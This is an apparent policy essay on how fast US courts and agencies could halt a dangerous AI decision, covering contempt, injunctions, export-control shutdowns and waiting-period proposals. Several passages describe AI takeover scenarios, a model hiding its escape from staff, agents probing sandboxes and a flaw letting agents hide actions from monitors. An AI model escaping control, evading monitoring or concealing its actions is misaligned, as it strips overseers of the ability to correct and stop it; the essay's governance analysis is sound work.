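For a court order, most of the delay would come before those 35 seconds. The lab's lawyers have to read the order and work out which jobs it covers, and a manager has to tell the engineers. This could take an hour or two if the order is clear and the lab is prepared. If the order is vague, the lawyers may want to ask the judge what it means while the model keeps running.

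OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1 also showed that a lab can stop much more than one job. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A judge who banned all use of a lab's models could accidentally ban this kind of testing, so the order should allow supervised safety tests, like those that expose Agent-4 in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

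The judge would then need to know whether the lab had stopped. Courts usually rely on sworn statements from the company, though they can appoint a neutral expert to check. Even an honest lab could be wrong if its monitoring missed some of what its AI was doing. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes.

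### What a judge can do about a company that refuses

Contempt is a court's power to punish or pressure people who disobey its orders. Civil contempt is meant to make someone comply, usually with a fine for each day of delay. A judge can also jail an executive who has the power to comply, and release them when they do. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. It requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the person willfully broke a clear order, and a jury trial if the punishment is serious.

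Whether contempt is civil or criminal affects how fast a judge can act. In *International Union v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had announced in advance that he would fine a striking union each time it broke a detailed set of rules, and the fines came to more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial. A daily fine until a lab switches off a model would probably still count as civil, but large fines for breaking a long list of rules about AI research might count as criminal.

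Civil contempt can take from days to more than a year. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case against OpenAI, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its store. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting sales. Epic Games asked her in March 2024 to hold Apple in contempt. She did so on April 30, 2025, more than 13 months later, and Apple changed its US rules within days.

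Apple adopted a policy it could defend as compliance rather than openly refusing, and the judge needed hearings and internal documents to establish that the policy didn't comply. A lab could do the same by calling a forbidden training run "safety research". Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a judge shouldn't impose civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered the conduct.

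A judge could move much faster if the lab ignored a clear order, but fines might not stop it. At $10 million a day, they would total about $600 million over OpenBrain's two-month lead over its rival in *AI 2027*, and a company that expected to build superintelligence might gladly pay that. The threat of jail would probably affect its managers more than fines would.

### J.G.G. v. Trump: a judge orders planes to turn around

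The government is harder to pressure than a company because it controls the prosecutors and marshals who enforce court orders. The best-documented recent case is *J.G.G. v. Trump*, in which Venezuelan detainees challenged deportations under the Alien Enemies Act. Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry* gives the times below for March 15, 2025.

| Washington time | What happened |
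|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Lawyers for five detainees sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. |
| 9:40 a.m. | Judge James Boasberg issues a TRO protecting the five. Officials take them off the planes. |
| About 4 p.m. | The government publishes the proclamation that authorizes the deportations. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Boasberg opens a hearing on protecting the whole group. |
| 5:22 p.m. | He adjourns so that the government's lawyer can find out whether any flights are planned. |
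| 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave for El Salvador, with a stop in Honduras. |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg extends protection to the group and tells the lawyer that anyone in the air must come back. |
| 6:48 p.m. | A government lawyer emails the agencies about the order. |
| 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg's written order bars the government from "removing" members of the group. It doesn't mention planes. |
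| After midnight | The planes land in El Salvador, and officials hand over the men. |

The court moved very fast, protecting the whole group in about 17 and a half hours, but the planes had already left. The order could still have worked, because the agencies had the email more than five hours before the landings. Officials could also have brought people back, as they later did with the women on board, whom El Salvador wouldn't take.

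The morning order worked for the five people it covered. This suggests that a plaintiff should ask for a brief freeze in the first hours of a case, before the other side learns from a hearing that time is short. Otherwise, a lab that expected to lose could start handing over control before the judge ruled.

According to a Just Security article, senior Justice Department officials advised that the written order didn't cover people who had already left the country. The article's author considers this reading so implausible that the officials must have known it was wrong. Appeals judges Rao and Walker were more sympathetic in 2026, holding over Judge Childs's dissent that the order wasn't clear enough to support a charge of criminal contempt.

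Boasberg's spoken instruction was hard to misunderstand, so the critics seem to be right about what he meant. But leaving it out of the written order gave officials an argument that has helped them for well over a year. A judge halting an AI model should state in the written order that it also covers jobs already running.

### Eighteen months of contempt proceedings

On April 7, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to lift Boasberg's TRO because the detainees should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. All nine justices agreed that the government must give people notice and time to challenge their removal. The ruling didn't excuse earlier violations, since people have to obey an order until a court lifts it.

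Nine days later, Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt. His order gave the government until April 23 to explain how it would remedy the violation or to name the officials who had decided not to stop the transfers.

He planned to ask the Justice Department to prosecute, as the criminal rules require. If it declined, he would appoint another lawyer to do it. The appeals court in Washington never let him get that far:

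- On August 8, 2025, the D.C. Circuit (2025) threw out his probable-cause finding by two votes to one.
- On November 14, the full court voted 8–3 not to revive the finding. Several judges wrote that he could still resume his inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025).
- On April 14, 2026, after he had resumed it, Rao and colleagues ordered him to end it, again by two votes to one.
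- On September 29, the full court heard three hours of argument. Its judges often seemed deeply skeptical of the government's case but gave no date for a ruling, as Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reported.

That hearing came 563 days after the flights. The men had spent four months in a Salvadoran prison before most of them went to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

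Even a conviction might not lead to punishment, because a president can pardon criminal contempt of a federal court, as Trump did for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, in 2017. Just Security also notes that federal courts have almost never punished executive officials for criminal contempt over disobedience outside the courtroom. An official deciding whether to obey an order about an AI model would probably know this.

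### How often officials disobey

The broadest count comes from the Washington Post, which reviewed 337 lawsuits against the Trump administration's policies in July 2025. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 of them. In 57 of those (about 35 percent), plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying a ruling or frustrating the court's oversight.

The count covers accusations of slow compliance and misleading statements as well as outright refusal, and it leaves out how many orders officials eventually obeyed. The accusations are too common to dismiss as isolated cases, but they don't show that the government ignores a third of the rulings against it.

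In a narrower count in January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders in 74 cases that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated that month. Most concerned individual detainees, for example by requiring someone's release or a bond hearing by a certain date. Schiltz didn't give the total number of orders, so his list doesn't show what share ICE violated.

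The threat of contempt did work quickly in one of those cases. Schiltz ordered ICE's acting director to appear in court in person to explain why a man was still in detention, and the agency released the man the next day.

An order about a frontier model would differ from most of these, because senior officials would know about it and a few people could carry it out. The government obeyed Anthropic's injunction for over five months, but that injunction restricted the government very little. A president who believed a model was essential to staying ahead of China would have a much stronger reason to resist.

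### Whom an order against the government protects

A court order against the government may protect only the plaintiffs who won it. Several judges had blocked Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship nationwide, but in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. They may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but their orders must be no broader than that requires.

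Plaintiffs can still sue as a class, meaning on behalf of everyone in the same position, and courts can act on these suits quickly. Boasberg provisionally approved a class in *J.G.G.* on the day of the suit, and a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children 13 days after *CASA*. States can also argue that only a broad order would fully protect them.

*CASA* would matter most for AI systems that make decisions about individuals. If an agency used a model to decide who gets benefits, a judge could stop the agency from using it on the plaintiff but let the agency keep using it for everyone else.

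*CASA* should matter less in a takeover case, because nobody can switch off a model for only one plaintiff. Justice Barrett, who wrote the majority opinion, gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor over loud music. The judge can only order the neighbor to turn the music down, which benefits the whole street. An order not to give a model control of military networks would work the same way, if the plaintiff had standing. A suit against a private lab in state court would avoid *CASA*, because the decision concerns the powers of federal courts.

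### When someone else has a copy

An order can also fail even when the defendant fully obeys it. In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued on March 8 to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on March 26, 18 days after the suit.

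Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he granted the injunction because a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This is one of the few cases in which a judge has openly let the size of a possible catastrophe make up for its low probability. The Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to ask for such an order, and a plaintiff suing an AI lab would lack that support.

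The magazine obeyed the order for about six months. During that time Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, put much of the same material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped *United States v. Progressive* the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue.

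A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. An order against the original lab wouldn't stop a thief, or someone who had already downloaded an openly published model, from running it. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of Agent-2 takes less than two hours, so even a fast judge couldn't prevent it in time.

The parallel isn't exact, because readers of the Press Connection got everything the government had wanted to keep secret, while someone with stolen weights still needs a great many chips to run thousands of copies or train a better model. An order that stopped the lab with the most computing power could therefore still slow things down after a leak, though it would also help the thief catch up.

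Foreign developers pose a similar problem. A US judge can order a US company to stop a training run in its data center in another country, because the order binds the company wherever it acts. A foreign lab with no staff, money or customers in the United States can ignore the judge. Congress partly solved this problem with TikTok by threatening to penalize the US app stores and hosting companies that served the app. Without such a law, a plaintiff would have to sue the lab's US suppliers or show that they were knowingly helping to violate an order.

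### When the model no longer obeys

Everything so far assumes that someone can still switch the model off. If the lab has lost control of it, threatening the managers with jail won't help. A person who can't comply with an order has a defense to civil contempt, because pressure can't make them comply.

The judge could turn to other people who still have some control, such as the owners of the data centers or the power companies that supply them. The All Writs Act, which the justices used to stop the Texas deportations in *A.A.R.P.*, also lets federal courts require outsiders to help carry out their orders. But somebody would have to find every copy of the model first. Large models run in data centers around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that a company may not control all of those data centers.

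Politicians have started to propose shutdown systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. A Senate bill would leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Stan also reports that California's governor signed an order that month directing the state to promote an off switch for the most capable models and to test it regularly. Such tests would help courts too, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed on September 20 with no sign that the agent had tampered with it.

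A model that had escaped human control might also hide the fact. In Clymer's scenario, the staff don't know that U3 has taken over their infrastructure, so they could sincerely tell a judge under oath that they had complied. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials and managers who received an order in December 2027 would probably ask Agent-5 how to respond.

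## Which decision windows a court could meet

A US court could probably stop a dangerous decision about an AI system if the decision stayed open for six months. With four weeks, the court would have time if the danger were public from the start and the plaintiff asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO). It would almost never be able to act within three days.

### Adding up the stages

A lab may know about a danger long before anyone able to sue does, so it helps to split the time to find out into detection and disclosure:

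court response time = detection + disclosure + filing + ruling + compliance

The detection stage ends when someone first notices the danger, and the disclosure stage ends when someone who could sue hears about it. The table gives each stage a low, middle and high value in days. Most of these values come from real disputes, and the rest are assumptions.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Where the values come from |
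|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 15 | 54 | Low: assumes a test catches the danger at once. Middle and high: OpenAI's time to identify the Hugging Face attack, counted from the outage and from its agents' first internet access |
| Disclosure | 1 | 30 | 90 | Low: assumes an employee calls an attorney general. Middle: roughly the gap between memo and leak in *AI 2027*. High: roughly the Australian Medicare breach |
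| Filing | 1 | 10 | 68 | Low: assumes a willing witness and lawyers who are ready. Middle: Anthropic. High: Florida's request for an injunction, counted from the day the public learned of OpenAI's role in the break-in |
| Ruling | 1 | 17 | 95 | Low: the same-day TRO in *J.G.G.* Middle: Anthropic. High: Musk |
| Compliance | 0 | 7 | 30 | Low: a willing lab, within hours. Middle: the week before Anthropic's injunction took effect. High: assumes a lab that reads the order narrowly until the judge clarifies it |
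| **Total** | **3** | **79** | **337** | |

No real case matches any of the three columns. A case would reach the low total only if everything went right, and the high total only if everything went wrong. The detection times may be too short, because the Hugging Face attack was fairly easy to spot and a model hiding its behavior might never be caught.

The next table compares the totals with three windows.

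| Window | Low total (3 days) | Middle total (79 days) | High total (337 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | No time to spare | 76 days late | 334 days late |
| 4 weeks (28 days) | 25 days to spare | 51 days late | 309 days late |
| 6 months (182 days) | 179 days to spare | 103 days to spare | 155 days late |

In a three-day window, the timing of disclosure matters most. A plaintiff who learns of the danger on the second day has lost a third of the window. If the danger is public from the start, the low total falls to two days, which leaves one day for mistakes. Missing the 10 a.m. notice deadline in a California court could use up that day.

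If the window is four weeks, the middle value for disclosure alone is longer than the window. If the danger became public on the first day, the detection and disclosure stages would drop out, but the other three would still take 34 days, half of them for the ruling. The plaintiff would do better to ask for a TRO. If the judge granted one in three days, as in Jane Doe's case against OpenAI, and it took effect at once, the total would be 13 days.

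If the decision window is six months, the middle total leaves more than three months to spare, but the high total is too long. The ruling is the longest stage in the high total, at 95 days. Disclosure takes almost as long and the other stages are slow too, so cutting the ruling to 17 days would still leave the plaintiff 77 days late.

### Keeping the order in force

A court order that arrives in time only postpones the dangerous choice, so it has to last until the lab changes its plans or someone makes the model safe. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers need a few weeks to examine the model Agent-4, and a temporary restraining order extended to 28 days might be just long enough.

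If the danger lasted for months, appeals would become the main problem. In the middle case, an order that took effect on day 79 would have to stay in force for another 103 days to cover a six-month window. The Supreme Court lifted the two halts that protected Venezuelan migrants after 49 and 28 days. Anthropic's preliminary injunction lasted 147 days, until the final judgment, but the government never asked for an emergency stay.

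These sums cover only speed. A plaintiff without standing, or without evidence that harm is likely, loses however quickly the judge works.

### Secret choices and leaked ones

The window for stopping Agent-4 in *AI 2027* opens after OpenBrain's tests have caught the model, so detection takes no time. Whether a court could act in time then depends on who tells an outsider. The table uses the middle values unless otherwise noted.

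| Choice in *AI 2027* | Window | Court response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep using Agent-4, if a researcher alerts an attorney general within a day of the memo | 62–121 days | 35 days | Yes |
| The same choice, counted from the newspaper story | 31–91 days | 34 days | Probably |
| The committee's first vote, counted from the newspaper story | Probably 1–2 weeks | 34 days, or 5 with a TRO as fast as Jane Doe's | Only with a fast TRO |
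| Whether to give Agent-5 more autonomy | Up to 60 days | No plaintiff knows | No |
| Whether to let Safer-3 design a superintelligence | 1–3 months | No plaintiff knows until the window has closed | No |

The five days in the third row run from the first letter Doe's lawyers sent OpenAI until the judge's order. OpenAI had little reason to fight Doe's request, but OpenBrain would fight hard to keep its best model.

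In the first row, how much time the state has could depend on one employee. If the employee calls an attorney general on the day of the memo, the state would have roughly one to three months more than it needs. If the employee instead goes to a newspaper a month later, the state may have no time to spare.

A lawsuit over a leaked decision could also help a court deal with later decisions that the lab makes in secret. If a state sued over Agent-4 in October 2027, the case would already be open in November, when OpenBrain starts to use Agent-5. Without an open case, nobody would have a reason to ask about the new model. With one, the judge could order the company to report any new model it put to work, or ask its lawyers in court about its plans.

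In other scenarios, courts would have less to act on, because the decisive choice is a private instruction or because, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, no single decision stands out.

### Whether courts are too slow for AI in general

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues, mainly from copyright cases, that courts are failing to keep up with AI and that the delay itself affects who wins. By late 2022, it was obvious that courts would have to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted text. By one count, people have since filed 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had over 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a decision in the trial court.

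The AI industry grew quickly in the meantime. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the Times case went from docket entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's output logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

Wilf-Townsend argues that this growth makes judges less willing to rule against the companies. Most of these legal questions could reasonably go either way, and a judge with a choice will hesitate to wreck an industry that many businesses and investors depend on. The one copyright ruling that has led to major liability for an AI company, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned pirated copies and did not hold that training itself is illegal. Delay can also hurt AI companies, because a hospital that can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes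 may decide not to use the tool.

However, these examples are mostly about merits rulings. Someone trying to stop an irreversible choice first needs an interim order, which courts issue much faster. Wilf-Townsend calls Anthropic's preliminary injunction a fast form of relief, but notes that the company would have faced a long wait if the judge had refused it.

Judges can also speed up ordinary cases, as Wilf-Townsend accepts. Judge Lin heard Anthropic's request about two weeks after the company sued, on much shorter notice than usual. The justices protected the Texas detainees about nine hours after their appeal. Copyright cases move slowly partly because nobody expects a disaster on a particular date.

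The prospect of an order may change what a company does before any judge rules. OpenAI suspended the account of Jane Doe's alleged stalker after a letter from her lawyers. But it can also make a defendant hurry. In *J.G.G.*, two planes took off during a break in the hearing. A lab that expected to lose might hand over control sooner than planned.

So the copyright cases don't show that courts are too slow to freeze a dangerous project. But the point about dependence also applies to interim orders, because a judge has to compare the hardships of granting and denying one. In *AI 2027*, halting Agent-4 in October 2027 would mostly just reduce OpenBrain's lead. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, so a halt would also disrupt the government. An outsider who waits until then to sue has less time left and has to justify a more disruptive order.

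### How fast the executive branch can act

Executive officials can get a model switched off within hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

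The Commerce Department had acted after a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce then used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new regulations usually require. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies didn't review the decision first, and that a senior Commerce official told Congress no such review was required.

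Commerce therefore didn't need standing, a sworn witness or proof of irreparable harm. According to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply.

That customer, Legion LegalTech, was the one that sued, filing in Washington, D.C., on June 23, 11 days after the letter. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

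Anthropic negotiated instead. On June 26, the government allowed selected users to access Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by July 1. Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. After that, no one was challenging the directive's legality in court.

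Negotiation took 18 days, about half the 34 days between Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology and the date the injunction against the ban took effect. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies facing export controls consider whether talks would work faster and better than a lawsuit. If companies follow this advice, courts may have few chances to rule on export-control orders.

Officials acted quickly partly because they skipped the steps that might have caught a mistake. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any trick. But according to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. No neutral expert had to resolve this disagreement before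 hundreds of millions of people lost access. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which The Next Web says was testing the models at the time.

An export order would also be a poor way to stop an AI takeover. The danger in *AI 2027* comes from a model that the company uses internally, and American researchers could probably have kept running Agent-4 under a letter like the one Anthropic received. Officials would need another legal power to stop them. They would also have to be willing to use it, and in the race ending the government's representatives help run the committee that keeps Agent-4 running.

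### When the lab asks for the order

A lab could use a TRO or a preliminary injunction to suspend a government's emergency halt. It would usually get to court sooner than an outsider. The lab learns of the halt when it receives the order, so detection and disclosure take no time, and it already has lawyers, engineers who can testify and an obvious injury. If filing and ruling take only as long as their low values, a judge could lift the halt in two days.

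The June directive had several weak points that a lab could have attacked:

- **Remote use may not be an export.** The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on its website. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.
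- **Users never receive the model itself.** Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers.
- **The rule was about particular countries.** Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

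Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubts that the directive would remain in force if Anthropic challenged it. An order that no law authorized would be even weaker. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system for AI models unless Congress authorized it.

Rapid AI progress would also help a lab show irreparable harm. In its complaint, Legion called that progress "blistering" and said that a company can't regain the ground it loses during a suspension. OpenBrain could say the same about its two-month lead. Rapid progress makes a halt urgent for the public but also more harmful to the lab, and the lab can prove its harm more easily.

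The government would have good arguments too. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes a former official who points out that the export control law contains an exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging agency decisions. A lab would probably have to argue instead that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges often defer to the executive branch on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's other case, and the Supreme Court has granted most of the Trump administration's emergency requests. A federal halt would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge. A state's halt would be more vulnerable, especially if the federal government supported the lab.

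Taking this power away from judges would create a different danger, because officials can misuse a halt. Judge Lin found that they had done so when they banned Anthropic's technology. A judge who was unsure about a halt could lift part of it, for example by letting the public use a model again while leaving the lab barred from using it for AI research. That would protect the lab's customers without allowing the use that worries people most in takeover scenarios.

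### Ways to narrow the gap

Most proposals would either shorten one stage of the response or lengthen the window. The table shows how much each could cut from the middle total of 79 days if it worked as intended.

| Change | Assumed effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track review by judges chosen in advance | Ruling in 3 days, effective at once | 58 days |
| Mandatory notice to an attorney general | Disclosure in 3 days | 52 days |
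| Both | | 31 days |
| Both, plus outside evaluators inside the lab | Detection in 1 day | 17 days |

Faster courts alone wouldn't meet a four-week window. The plaintiff would still be 30 days late, because most of the delay comes before anyone files a case. Only the last row fits within 28 days.

**Fast-track review.** Wilf-Townsend suggests changing procedural rules to speed up AI cases. Congress could send them straight to an appeals court, but that saves little time without a deadline. TikTok's case skipped the trial court, and the D.C. Circuit still took 213 days to rule. The ruling took 200 days in Anthropic's case (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026), which also skipped the trial court. A law requiring a first ruling within 72 hours would help much more, though judges would make more mistakes under that pressure.

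The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, is a useful precedent for choosing judges in advance. The Chief Justice picks its judges, and they take turns on duty in Washington. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance first and ask the court for approval within seven days.

A similar rule for AI would let officials halt a model at once, but the halt would end unless a judge approved it within a week. The halt would be as fast as the June directive, and a lab wouldn't have to wait 18 days for someone to check the government's reasons. The judges would need technical advisers and security clearances. They would also need to hear from the lab, unlike the surveillance court, which normally hears only the government's side.

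**Mandatory notice.** California already requires labs to report some incidents, but not to its attorney general. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Officials need to see internal use because OpenBrain's most important choices concern models it hasn't released. But if the reporting deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, managers have a reason not to look hard for incidents.

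Outside evaluators could help with that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that all frontier labs give independent evaluators about the same access that employees have. Anthropic has started to work with such evaluators. For a court, it matters most whether evaluators may take their findings straight to an attorney general or must tell the company first.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

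Amodei also proposes that a lab that has trained a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could make the wait much longer.

The proposal would create a decision window of known length. At the middle total of 79 days, a court could act within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. With mandatory notice, the total falls to 52 days, which is short enough for either. If the lab had to announce the start of each wait, detection and disclosure might take almost no time, provided the tests revealed the danger.

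A waiting period would also make the case easier to win, which seems a bigger advantage than the extra days. Without one, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe. If a statute banned a particular use until a set date and allowed a state to ask for an injunction, the state would mainly have to show that the lab was about to break the ban, and the judge could write a short, precise order.

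In *AI 2027*, a 90-day wait for Agent-4 starting in September would have lasted into December, so OpenBrain couldn't have used the model to design Agent-5 by November. The Oversight Committee would have had time to hear from more experts before the design work went ahead.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. All three think the wait would slow AI progress too little. But it could still give a court the time it needs before a specific irreversible step, even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence.

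Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Olle Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop racing altogether, calls the promise lame in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A plaintiff who knew about the danger on the first day could get a TRO within the 14 days, but not a preliminary injunction if the court took as long as it did in Anthropic's own case. The promise is also voluntary, so an outsider would have trouble finding a legal basis to enforce it.

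Even a mandatory wait would cover only the use of a model to improve later models, so a lab could still give a new model control of its data centers or let the military rely on it. Companies could argue that a new model wasn't "significantly" stronger than the last one, or release many small upgrades to avoid the rule. A wait would also slow US labs relative to foreign ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
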